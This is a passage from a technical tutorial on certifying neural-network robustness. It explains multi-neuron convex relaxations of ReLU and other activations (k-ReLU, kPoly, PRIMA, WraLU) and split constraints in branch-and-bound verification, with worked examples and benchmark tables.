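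The problem is how much computation this takes. A layer with 100 unstable neurons can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, pieces. Computing a hull usually also requires listing the corners of the pieces, and Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *PRIMA* that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For example, a box in n dimensions is defined by 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ corners.

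### Groups of k neurons

k-ReLU takes the hull only over small groups. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Divide the unstable neurons into separate groups of k.
2. Enclose each group's inputs in a polyhedron P by computing an upper bound on every sum a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is not 0.
3. Intersect P with each of the 2ᵏ sign patterns of the group.
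4. Take the convex hull of the resulting pieces, which gives linear inequalities on the group's k inputs and k outputs.
5. Impose the inequalities from all the groups, together with S.

With k = 1, P is the interval from l to u, the pieces are the two segments of the ReLU's graph, and the hull is the triangle.

The second step has 3ᵏ − 1 choices of coefficients, each giving one constraint. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, counts 2k of these as the ordinary bounds l and u, and the other 3ᵏ − 2k − 1 relate several inputs. A pair of neurons has eight constraints, four of which bound x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from above and below. A group of three has 26, of which 20 relate several inputs.

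Ideally, P would contain only those combinations of the group's inputs that S allows, but computing this set exactly takes too long. The bounds on the sums are much easier to compute. Roth explains that it is enough to add a neuron to the layer for each sum and bound it with any existing method for bounding neurons. Singh and colleagues chose the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 because they gave the most precise results in their experiments. Roth considers it an open problem whether theory can identify the best coefficients or the best way to group the neurons.

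On the toy network, x₁ − x₂ is always 0.5. The constraints with coefficients 1 and −1 enforce this, so P is the same segment as S and 2-ReLU gives the exact bound. 2-ReLU is also exact for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where the constraints force the two inputs to be equal.

### Two neurons on a diamond

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with two neurons whose inputs fill the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2. Each input ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles give the upper limits

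y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁/2 and y₂ ≤ 1 + x₂/2

At the origin, both outputs should be 0, but the triangles allow y₁ = y₂ = 1. 2-ReLU keeps the lower limits y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each neuron and replaces both upper limits with a single inequality:

2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2

This inequality restates the diamond constraint. If y = ReLU(x), then 2y − x = |x|, so the left-hand side equals |x₁| + |x₂| for true outputs. Adding the two triangle limits gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. The joint inequality gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which lowers the limit by 1 at every input.

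To check that the five inequalities describe the hull exactly, write any point that satisfies them as a weighted average of true executions, as for the triangle. The weights are:

- y₁/2 on the input (2, 0)
- (y₁ − x₁)/2 on the input (−2, 0)
- y₂/2 on the input (0, 2)
- (y₂ − x₂)/2 on the input (0, −2)
- 1 minus the other four on the input (0, 0)

The weights add up to 1 and reproduce both inputs and both outputs. The first four are non-negative because of the lower limits, and the last is non-negative exactly when the joint inequality holds.

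### A bound that falls from 5 to 4

The same diamond appears in the small network that Singh and colleagues use as a worked example. It has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

y₁ = ReLU(v₁ + v₂)

y₂ = ReLU(v₁ − v₂)

and the output of interest is y₁ + 2y₂. (The network applies one more ReLU to this sum, which has no effect because the sum is never negative.) The task is to prove that the output, which Singh and colleagues call x₉, is at most 4. The caption of their figure gives the property as x₉ ≤ 2, but this is a misprint, since the input (1, −1) produces an output of 4.

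With the triangles, the upper limits are y₁ ≤ 1 + (v₁ + v₂)/2 and y₂ ≤ 1 + (v₁ − v₂)/2, so

y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 3 + 1.5v₁ − 0.5v₂ ≤ 5

The bound reaches 5 at the input (1, −1). The second neuron's output there is correctly 2, but the triangle lets the first neuron output 1 when its true output is 0. A linear programme over the full triangles also gives 5, so the proof fails.

The two pre-activations are v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂. Their absolute values sum to twice the larger of |v₁| and |v₂|, which is at most 2, so the pre-activations lie in the diamond. The joint inequality then becomes y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + v₁ ≤ 2. Since y₂ is also at most 2, adding the two bounds gives y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4, which proves the property.

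This example shows that 2-ReLU improves on the triangles, but it does not show that joint constraints are necessary. The multivariate relaxation of one neuron gives y₁ ≤ 1 + v₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − v₂, so the output is at most 3 − v₂, which is also at most 4.

### When joint relaxation is tighter

Singh and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that k-ReLU is strictly tighter than the triangles if P is strictly smaller than the box given by l and u for at least one group. A smaller P gives smaller pieces, which have a smaller hull. If P is the whole box, Salman and colleagues' result on layers whose inputs fill their box implies that the hull is the same as the triangles taken together, so all the gain comes from the relations between the inputs.

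The theorem needs a qualification, because the last step intersects the hull with S, which can remove the difference. Suppose S allows the part of the square [−1, 1]² where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, but the verifier's bound on the sum is only x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1. P is then smaller than the square, yet for every input in S, its hull allows the same outputs as two triangles. With the exact bound of 0, the hull is tighter and, at the origin, for example, excludes y₁ = 1/2 together with y₂ = 0. Computing the hull of a loose P can therefore give no improvement over the triangles.

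There is also no gain if a layer has only one unstable neuron. k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons, so its relaxation of this neuron is the triangle for any k. Mao and colleagues give the example of x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the one-neuron network for the maximum of two numbers. The neuron that passes x₂ on is stable, so k-ReLU leaves it out and the upper bound on [0, 1]² stays at 3/2. For their theoretical work, they use a stronger relaxation that also includes the inputs of stable neurons and gives the exact bound of 1.

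The multivariate relaxation of one neuron gives 1 here too. On the toy network the order is reversed. There, 2-ReLU gives the exact 0.2 and the multivariate relaxation gives only −0.05, so neither method is always tighter.

### Building larger groups from smaller ones

The time needed to compute an exact hull rises steeply with k. According to Müller and colleagues, the standard computation takes several minutes for a group of four neurons, and verifying one image can require many groups. Singh and colleagues therefore compute exact hulls only for groups of two or three.

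For larger groups, the verifier takes every subset of some smaller size, computes the hull for each subset and imposes all the resulting inequalities. A group of five neurons contains ten subsets of three, so the verifier computes ten hulls of eight pieces in six dimensions instead of one hull of 32 pieces in ten dimensions. This may lose some relations among all five neurons, but because the subsets overlap, each neuron shares constraints with all four others, rather than with only two as it would in a separate group of three.

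### The kPoly verifier

Singh and colleagues combined k-ReLU with DeepPoly in a verifier called kPoly. DeepPoly supplies S and the bounds on the sums. kPoly groups the neurons whose triangles have the largest areas, since these lose the most precision. On fully connected networks, it solves linear programmes with the joint constraints to tighten l and u for every neuron that can be active, and DeepPoly then uses the tighter bounds. On all networks, if DeepPoly fails to prove the property, kPoly tries to prove it with a linear programme that includes the joint constraints.

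One experiment measured the effect of k on the 9 × 200 MNIST network with ε = 0.015. It computed lower and upper bounds for each of the ten class scores, then the volume of the ten-dimensional box these bounds define. The last column of the table gives the side length of a ten-dimensional cube with the same volume.

| k | Volume of the output box | Side of an equal cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 29 |
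| 2 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 3.5 |

Going from single neurons to pairs reduces the volume by nearly seven orders of magnitude, but most of that factor comes from having ten dimensions. The typical range of a score shrinks by a factor of about five, and going from pairs to triples shrinks that range by a further factor of 1.7.

The main experiment compared how many of the first 1,000 test images kPoly, DeepPoly and RefineZono certified, excluding images the network misclassified. RefineZono uses solvers to refine the bounds of DeepZ. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time per image. The upper limits in the last column come from Müller and colleagues.

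| Network | k | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 3 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 2 | 182 (0.4 s) | 304 (411 s) | 369 (171 s) | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 2 | 292 (0.5 s) | 341 (570 s) | 574 (187 s) | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 2 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | varies | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) | not given |
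| MNIST, large convolutional | 5 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | varies | 359 (4 s) | 347 (716 s) | 399 (86 s) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 5 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | varies | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) | 290 |

kPoly certified the most images on every network and was faster than RefineZono on all but the last. The gains over DeepPoly are large on the first five networks, which had ordinary training: between 187 and 282 additional images. On the other four, which had adversarial or certified training, kPoly added between 2 and 40. Even so, on the 9 × 200 network, 405 images that might be robust remained uncertified.

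Only part of the gain comes from joint constraints. On the fully connected networks, kPoly also used an exact mixed-integer encoding to refine bounds at the second ReLU layer, and it solved linear programmes, which DeepPoly does not use. A smaller test, on the first 100 images for the small convolutional MNIST network, better isolates the effect of joint constraints. kPoly certified 20 images with k = 1 and 35 with joint constraints. The k = 1 version took only 9 seconds per image. When Singh and colleagues grouped the neurons at random instead of by triangle area, kPoly still certified 34, so on this sample the joint constraints mattered much more than the choice of grouping.

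Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the other way past the barrier on seven of these networks, using OptC2V, their linear programme with multivariate constraints. OptC2V certified more images than kPoly on five of them, including 436 against 347 on the small convolutional MNIST network. kPoly certified 12 more on the 6 × 100 network and one more on the small CIFAR-10 network. kPoly also took less time on five of the seven, although the two teams' times may not be directly comparable. Small differences in the counts mean little, since DeepPoly's count for the large convolutional MNIST network differs between the two studies (711 and 652).

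### Objections to the cost and the evidence

NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, published three reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer worried mainly that the method solves a linear programme for every neuron it tightens, and that the computation this takes could grow faster than the network. The draft gave only the solvers' time limits, so readers couldn't judge the total time. The same reviewer found no results labelled as CIFAR-10 and no comparison with several other scalable verifiers. Another objected that the grouping and the choice of P were arbitrary, and found some of the notation confusing.

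The third reviewer pointed out that the certified rates were low, at 45% on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 23% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, well below the rates in other work. That comparison partly reflects differences between the networks rather than the verifiers, because networks trained to be verified have higher certified rates with any method. The reply to the reviewer included a test of an additional network on 100 images, which the reviewer considered too small to support conclusions.

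The final paper addresses several of these points. It gives average times per image and includes three CIFAR-10 networks, the largest with more than 100,000 neurons, each tested on the first 1,000 images. It still compares kPoly with only two other verifiers and doesn't measure how the time grows with width or depth alone.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, argue that generating joint constraints for every neuron takes too much computation, so they generate them only for a small subset. They choose these neurons with the same kind of heuristic that branch and bound uses to decide where to split. On fully connected MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries with this method than its standard version did, in 17% less time.

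## Approximating the convex hull for larger groups

Relaxing ReLUs jointly tightens the bounds, but computing exact hulls is practical only for a few small groups. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 161,700 groups of three and almost four million groups of four. Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, timed exact hulls for random input regions. A group of three took 0.4 seconds on average and gave about 390 inequalities. A group of four took about ten minutes and gave 38,000 inequalities, all of which would go into the linear programme.

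PRIMA (Müller et al.) replaces the exact hull with a slightly larger polytope that takes milliseconds to compute. It uses the time saved mostly to handle more groups rather than larger ones, and the groups can overlap. Its other steps are the same as those of k-ReLU.

### Two descriptions of a polytope

A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. It is also the convex hull of its corners, so a list of corners describes it too. Two polytopes can be intersected by combining their lists of inequalities, and their convex hull can be taken by combining their lists of corners. Converting one description into the other is hard, but a verifier has to do it because it needs the hull of several pieces and the linear programme accepts only inequalities.

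PRIMA computes hulls through duality. The dual of a polytope with the origin in its interior is the set of all y such that x·y ≤ 1 for every x in the polytope. Each corner of the polytope becomes an inequality of the dual, and each inequality becomes a corner. Enlarging a polytope shrinks its dual, and the dual of the convex hull of two polytopes is the intersection of their duals.

Intervals are the simplest example. The dual of [−1, 2] is [−1, 1/2], because y must satisfy −y ≤ 1 and 2y ≤ 1. The dual of [−4, 1] is [−1/4, 1]. The two duals intersect in [−1/4, 1/2], whose own dual is [−4, 2], the hull of the original intervals. Suppose an algorithm finds only part of the intersection, such as [−1/4, 1/4]. Its dual is [−4, 4], which is too large but still contains both intervals. Missing part of the intersection therefore costs precision but not soundness. (PRIMA adds one coordinate and works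 with cones, so the origin does not have to be inside the polytope.)

### The partial double description method

The standard double description method keeps both lists exact. It adds the second polytope's inequalities one at a time and recomputes all the corners after each one. Every step can create quadratically many new corners, so the list of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inequalities.

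The partial double description method of Müller and colleagues keeps the list of inequalities complete but accepts an incomplete list of corners. Working with the two duals, it does the following:

1. Check which corners of the first polytope satisfy all the inequalities of the second.
2. Draw a line segment from every corner that does to every corner that does not, and record where the segment first reaches the boundary of one of the second polytope's inequalities.
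3. Exchange the two polytopes, repeat, and pool the points from both directions.
4. Delete a point if another point lies on all the same boundaries.

Every recorded point satisfies both sets of inequalities because it lies on a segment between two points of the first polytope, at or before the place where the segment leaves the second. The points therefore span a region inside the intersection, and translating them back gives a polytope that contains the whole hull. Deleting points can only make this polytope larger, so the result stays sound.

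Müller and colleagues proved that the method is exact for polytopes with up to three dimensions, if both input descriptions are exact. In three dimensions, a corner of the intersection lies on three boundary planes. If all three belong to one polytope, its list already contains the corner. Otherwise, two belong to one polytope and the third to the other. The corner then lies on an edge of the first polytope, and the method finds it on the segment between that edge's ends. In four dimensions, a corner can lie on two boundaries from each polytope, and the method can miss it.

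For two polytopes with at most a inequalities and c corners each, the worst-case running time is proportional to

c·a⁴ + a² log(a²)

The fourth power arises because the segments can produce about a² points, which the last step compares in pairs. The growth is quadratic according to the paper's overview, but its theorem gives the fourth power. By contrast, the time for an exact hull in d dimensions grows like c to the power ⌊d/2⌋. The polynomial bound applies to one hull of two polytopes. A group of k ReLUs needs 2ᵏ − 1 such hulls, and its input region starts with 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, so the total work is still exponential in k.

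### Lifting one output at a time

PRIMA's other algorithm, the split-bound-lift method, determines which hulls to compute. It splits the input region by the sign of each neuron's input, then adds the outputs one at a time and merges the pieces in pairs.

Müller and colleagues illustrate it with two ReLUs whose inputs fill the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, with the top cut off at x₂ = 1.2. Splitting at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 gives four pieces. The first lift adds y₂. In the left half of the diamond, the upper piece has y₂ = x₂ and the lower piece has y₂ = 0. The hull of these two pieces, in the space of x₁, x₂ and y₂, is

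x₁ ≤ 0, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x₂

y₂ ≤ 0.75 + 0.375x₂

2y₂ − x₂ ≤ 2 + x₁

The second line is the triangle's upper side for an input between −2 and 1.2. The third restates the diamond constraint, as the joint inequality did in the k-ReLU example. The right half gives the same inequalities with the sign of x₁ reversed.

The second lift adds y₁, which is 0 in the left half and x₁ in the right half. Merging the halves gives

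y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₁, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x₂

y₂ ≤ 0.75 + 0.375x₂

2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2

At the origin, the triangles allow y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.75 together, but the joint inequality limits y₁ + y₂ to 1. These six inequalities describe the exact hull, even though the second merge is in four dimensions, where the method doesn't guarantee exactness.

Adding both outputs at once would put every merge in four dimensions. Adding them one at a time keeps the early merges in fewer dimensions, which saves time and loses less precision. But PRIMA normally uses groups of three, whose merges are in four, five and six dimensions, so the exactness theorem does not apply to them.

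The approximation loses little precision in practice. Müller and colleagues examined about 360 groups of three neurons from the verification of one MNIST image. PRIMA's polytopes had about 5% more volume than the exact hulls on average, while the triangle relaxation had four times the volume of the exact hulls. PRIMA produced 44 inequalities per group instead of 156 and was about 200 times faster than the exact computation.

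### Choosing overlapping groups

PRIMA sorts a layer's unstable neurons by the area of their triangles and divides them into sets of a fixed size, often 100. Within each set, it picks groups of k neurons so that no two groups share more than a chosen number of neurons. If groups of three may share at most one neuron, no pair of neurons can appear in two groups. A set of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and each group contains three, so PRIMA picks at most 1,650 of the 161,700 possible groups of three.

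To test this rule, Müller and colleagues measured how much the joint constraints raised the margin's lower bound above what the triangles gave on 100 CIFAR-10 images. A random tenth of the groups achieved 37% of the improvement from all of them. The same number of groups drawn entirely at random gave about 10% less improvement than the rule did, and matching the rule took twice as many random groups. Random draws leave some neurons out and cover others repeatedly. The number of groups therefore matters more than which ones a verifier picks, which agrees with kPoly's earlier test of random grouping.

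### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

k-ReLU depends on each neuron being linear on either side of zero. Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so PRIMA splits each neuron's input range at one point and encloses the curve between two lines on each side. It chooses the split point that minimises the enclosed area, then lifts the pieces as before. For max pooling, it splits the inputs into regions according to which input is largest. In each region the output equals that input, so the pieces are exact.

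Lifting one output at a time matters much more for curved activations, because each piece is then a region between two lines, and adding an output doubles the number of corners. Computing the exact hull of the pieces directly for three neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA takes 10 milliseconds.

Müller and colleagues tested eight MNIST networks with these activations on 100 images each. DeepPoly, which relaxes neurons separately, certified between 16 and 43 images per network, and PRIMA certified between 30 and 73. The largest gain was on a tanh network with layers of 100 neurons, where PRIMA certified 52 images and DeepPoly certified 18 at ε = 0.006. DeepPoly took at most one second per image, while PRIMA took between 28 and 336 seconds.

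PRIMA was also used to bound the steering angle predicted by a driving network with 107,032 neurons and both ReLU and tanh activations. At ε = 2/255, single-neuron bounds certified a mean steering error of at most 18.35°, and PRIMA lowered this to 17.05°. Attacks reached 11.46°, so PRIMA closed about a fifth of the gap between the single-neuron bound and the attacks. The time per image rose from 2.4 seconds to four minutes.

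### PRIMA against kPoly and OptC2V

The main comparison uses the first 1,000 test images and the same networks as the earlier kPoly experiments. Each entry gives the number of images certified and the average time per image. The last column counts the images without a known counterexample, and for the last four networks this count is lower than in the earlier kPoly table.

| Network | ε | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Upper limit |
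|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 347 (477 s) | 436 (55 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
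| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (5.5 s) | 790 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 458 (16 s) | 481 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 2/255 | 459 (346 s) | not given | 482 (128 s) | 550 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 245 (91 s) | not given | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

PRIMA certified the most images on every network. On the small convolutional MNIST network, it closed 69% of the gap between the better of the two older methods and the upper limit. On the four fully connected networks it closed only 10% to 30%, and on three of them one of the older methods took less time. The times are only roughly comparable because the OptC2V figures come from Tjandraatmadja et al., whose code was not available.

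PRIMA combines joint constraints with other techniques, including exact mixed-integer encodings of a few layers. Müller and colleagues measured their effects separately on the 6 × 100 network, using the first 100 images, at most 90 of which could be robust.

| Method | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 21 | 2.6 s |
| Joint constraints | 28 | 17 s |
| Triangles, with linear programmes for l and u | 27 | 24 s |
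| Joint constraints, with linear programmes for l and u | 45 | 99 s |
| Same, with exact encoding for the second layer's l and u | 54 | 115 s |
| Same, with the last two layers also encoded exactly | 60 | 189 s |

Joint constraints alone add seven images and tighter pre-activation bounds alone add six, but together they add 24. The combined gain is larger because tighter l and u shrink the input region of every group, and the resulting joint constraints tighten l and u in later layers.

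PRIMA can even certify more images with approximate hulls than with exact ones. On the same network, PRIMA with refined bounds certified 52 images in 313 seconds each using exact hulls, and 55 in 100 seconds each using approximate hulls. The exact relaxation is tighter, but its many inequalities slow the solver, which runs out of time more often while refining l and u.

PRIMA did not always certify more images than β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations. Out of 100 CIFAR-10 images, PRIMA certified 57 and β-CROWN 43 on one network, but on a larger, adversarially trained network PRIMA certified 43 and β-CROWN 46. β-CROWN computes its bounds on a GPU, while PRIMA solved its linear programmes on a CPU.

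### Building the upper faces directly

WraLU, a method by Ma and colleagues, approximates the hull without merging pieces. The lower side of the hull is already known to be y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each neuron, so WraLU only needs to build the upper side. It starts from the inequalities on the inputs and tightens each one by adding the outputs one at a time.

For the cut-off diamond, one of the input inequalities is 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. WraLU looks for the largest β for which 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ βy₁ holds at all the corners of the input region. Only the corners (2, 0) and (0.8, 1.2) have a positive y₁. They allow β up to 2 and 5 respectively, so β = 2. Repeating this for y₂ gives another coefficient of 2:

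2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2y₁ + 2y₂

This is the joint inequality that PRIMA found by merging four pieces. WraLU also tries subtracting a multiple of y − x for each neuron and keeps whichever version gives the tighter constraint. It needs the corners of the input region only once and produces no more upper inequalities than there are input inequalities.

WraLU is sound because a linear inequality that holds at every corner of the hull holds throughout it, and Ma and colleagues prove that checking the input region's corners is enough. But WraLU can miss inequalities that require a negative coefficient. For example, suppose the input region is defined by x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ −1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. When x₁ = x₂ = y₁ = 0, the exact hull limits y₂ to at most 2/3, while WraLU allows values up to 3/4.

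The table gives averages for random input regions. It expresses volume as a multiple of the exact hull's.

| Method | Time, three neurons | Inequalities | Volume | Time, four neurons | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 0.38 s | 394 | 1 | 596 s | 38,035 |
| PRIMA's method | 0.0011 s | 53 | 4.1 | 0.021 s | 282 |
| WraLU | 0.0004 s | 39 | 2.1 | 0.0008 s | 80 |
| Triangles | under 0.0001 s | 9 | 15 | under 0.0001 s | 12 |

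PRIMA's method looks much less precise here than in the measurements of Müller and colleagues, where its approximations were only 5% too large in volume. The method accepts only input regions whose inequalities have coefficients −1, 0 and 1, so Ma and colleagues first had to enclose each random region in a larger one of this form. Regions inside PRIMA already have this form, so WraLU's advantage in volume should be smaller there.

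The verification results support this. When Ma and colleagues used WraLU in PRIMA with groups of four neurons, the number of certified images changed by at most three on nine of ten standard networks. On the tenth, a large convolutional MNIST network, it fell from 53 to 46 out of 100 because of numerical problems. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, WraLU reduced the total number of inequalities across all images from 40 million to 15 million and halved the time spent computing hulls, but the total time fell by only 18%. Solving the linear programmes now takes most of the time. WraLU's gains were clearer on some wider networks. On one with two hidden layers and 2,058 neurons, it raised the number of certified images from 67 to 74 and took 9% less time.

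WraLU covers only ReLU and similar functions. *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* introduces *WraAct*, which extends the approach to sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. It encloses each activation with functions made of two linear pieces, which WraLU's technique can then handle. According to its project page, WraAct divides the input range into S-shaped and ReLU-like regions and combines their relaxations. On average, it is 400 times faster than PRIMA's method and 150 times as precise, and it produces half as many constraints. It handles groups of up to eight inputs within ten seconds. In one test on 100 images, it certified over 40, compared with under 10 using single-neuron bounds. *Support Triangle Machine* (2025) instead turns existing single-neuron approximations into tighter multi-neuron ones.

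### Constraining only selected neurons

Even when hulls are faster to compute, a linear programme can contain hundreds of thousands of inequalities. Shmuel and Katz's partial relaxation adds very few. It first runs DeepPoly, then gives every unstable neuron a score that estimates how wide the output's range remains after splitting on that neuron. It picks the layer with the highest total score and relaxes only the two or three highest-scoring neurons there.

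The method avoids computing a hull for these neurons by fixing the left-hand side of each inequality in advance and searching only for a valid constant on the right. Each left-hand side adds up the neurons' deviations, each measured from one of that neuron's relaxation lines and multiplied by −1, 0 or 1. Four neurons would already need 72 such sums per choice of lines. For each sum, the method computes an upper bound for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the largest, which is valid in all cases. Linear programmes then use the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network. The verifier Marabou runs this procedure once, before it starts splitting.

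Shmuel and Katz compared it with DeepPoly and with a version that relaxes nearly all unstable neurons in groups. Each query had a time limit of just under four hours.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
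| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

Relaxing selected neurons solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of them come from the 8 × 100 network, so the overall gain of 49% depends heavily on that network. On the network with bilinear and softmax layers, relaxing nearly all the neurons solved every query, seven more than the selective method, but took 6,485 seconds per solved query instead of 54. The method that relaxes nearly all the neurons is Shmuel and Katz's own version, which groups neurons by their order in the layer. They did not test PRIMA or WraLU, which generate constraints much faster, so the results don't show that selecting a few neurons is better than relaxing many with a fast hull method.

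### Where larger groups stop helping

Müller and colleagues certified 28 of 100 images in 6.5 seconds each on the 6 × 100 network by dividing the neurons into sets of 20 and relaxing groups of three. Using groups of four raised the time to 54 seconds, and letting groups of three share two neurons raised it to 68 seconds, but both still certified 28 images. Increasing the sets to 100 neurons didn't help either.

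Ma and colleagues found some benefit from larger groups on a smaller MNIST network with two hidden layers and 110 neurons. They ran WraLU inside PRIMA on 100 images with ε = 0.03, using sets of 100 neurons. The times and group counts below are totals for all the images.

| Group size | Neurons two groups may share | Groups | Certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (triangles) | none | none | 44 | 21 s |
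| 3 | 1 | 12,987 | 58 | 103 s |
| 4 | 1 | 5,500 | 62 | 145 s |
| 5 | 1 | 2,768 | 58 | 628 s |
| 3 | 2 | 461,375 | 65 | 2,059 s |
| 4 | 2 | 92,298 | 66 | 1,791 s |
| 5 | 2 | 31,415 | 71 | 7,067 s |
| 5 | 3 | 494,843 | 49 | 115,975 s |

Going from single neurons to groups of four certifies 18 more images with about two extra minutes of computing, but certifying another nine takes almost two more hours. Group size and overlap also have to grow together. If groups may share only one neuron, moving from groups of four to groups of five halves the number of groups, and the number of certified images falls from 62 to 58.

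The last row took 32 hours and certified only five more images than the triangles. Joint constraints only remove points from the triangles' region, so a looser relaxation cannot explain this result. Ma and colleagues report that linear programmes with hundreds of thousands of constraints often have rounding problems, which may lead the solver to wrongly find that no solution exists. Similarly, in the row above, the number certified fell from 71 to 66 when a second set of valid inequalities was added for the same 31,415 groups, even though this makes the relaxation at least as tight.

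## Joint constraints inside branch and bound

Adding joint constraints to one linear programme eventually stops helping, because the solver slows down or runs into rounding problems. Another way to use the computing time is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. Most branch-and-bound verifiers bound each case with single-neuron relaxations, but MN-BaB (2022) adds PRIMA's joint constraints.

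### A tree of cases

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property holds in this case, and the verifier drops it.
2. Otherwise, run the network on one input, such as the one where the lower bound is smallest. If the margin there is negative, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
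3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and add two cases to the list, one where its input x is at least 0 and one where x is at most 0.

If the list becomes empty, the property is true. On the toy network, the triangles give −0.05 for the whole region, and one split on the second neuron completes the proof:

```
whole region: -0.05
├── second neuron active (v ≥ 0): 0.7
└── second neuron inactive (v ≤ 0): 0.2
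```

Splitting on the first neuron is a worse choice. If the verifier keeps the old bounds l and u for the other neuron in the layer, as some do to save time, the tree grows to seven cases:

```
whole region: -0.05
├── first neuron active (v ≥ -0.5): -0.05
│   ├── second neuron active (v ≥ 0): 0.7
│   └── second neuron inactive (v ≤ 0): 0.2
└── first neuron inactive (v ≤ -0.5): -0.05
    ├── second neuron active (v ≥ 0): impossible
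    └── second neuron inactive (v ≤ 0): 0.2
```

Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error, because the neuron outputs x in one case and 0 in the other, and both are affine. In the toy network, all the error comes from the second neuron's triangle, so splitting the first neuron does not reduce the error.

With m unstable neurons, the tree can have up to 2^m cases at its lowest level. Twenty splits along every branch give more than a million cases. In practice, the tree stays smaller because the verifier never splits a case it has already proved. Its size depends on which neurons the verifier splits, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) states that the scalability of the whole method depends on this choice.

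### Split constraints in bound propagation

Each case adds constraints on the signs of the inputs to the neurons split so far. A linear programme can include these constraints, but ordinary bound propagation cannot, because it ends by minimising a linear function over the entire input box, including points that belong to other cases.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with Lagrange multipliers, the same device that dual methods use for equations. Suppose that g ≤ 0 is a constraint that every true execution in the case satisfies. Then for any multiplier β ≥ 0,

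min F ≥ min (F + βg)

The term βg is never positive on a true execution, so adding it cannot raise the margin there. Relaxing the right-hand side can only lower its value further. The result is therefore a sound lower bound for every non-negative β, and the verifier can search for the β that gives the highest bound.

Take the case where the first neuron of the toy network is active. Its output is exactly v + 0.5, and the second neuron's output is at most 0.5(v + 1), so

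F(v) ≥ 0.2 + 0.5v

The minimum of this function over the whole box is −0.3, which is worse than the bound before the split. But this case contains only inputs with v + 0.5 ≥ 0. Subtracting β(v + 0.5) with β = 0.5 cancels v and gives a bound of −0.05, which is the true minimum of the linear function within the case.

Multipliers also reveal impossible cases. When the first neuron is inactive and the second is active, v would have to be at most −0.5 and at least 0. The margin formula for this sign pattern is 0.2 − v, which ordinary bound propagation can only bound by −0.8, with no neuron left to split. With one multiplier for each split constraint, the function becomes

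0.2 − v + β₁(v + 0.5) − β₂v

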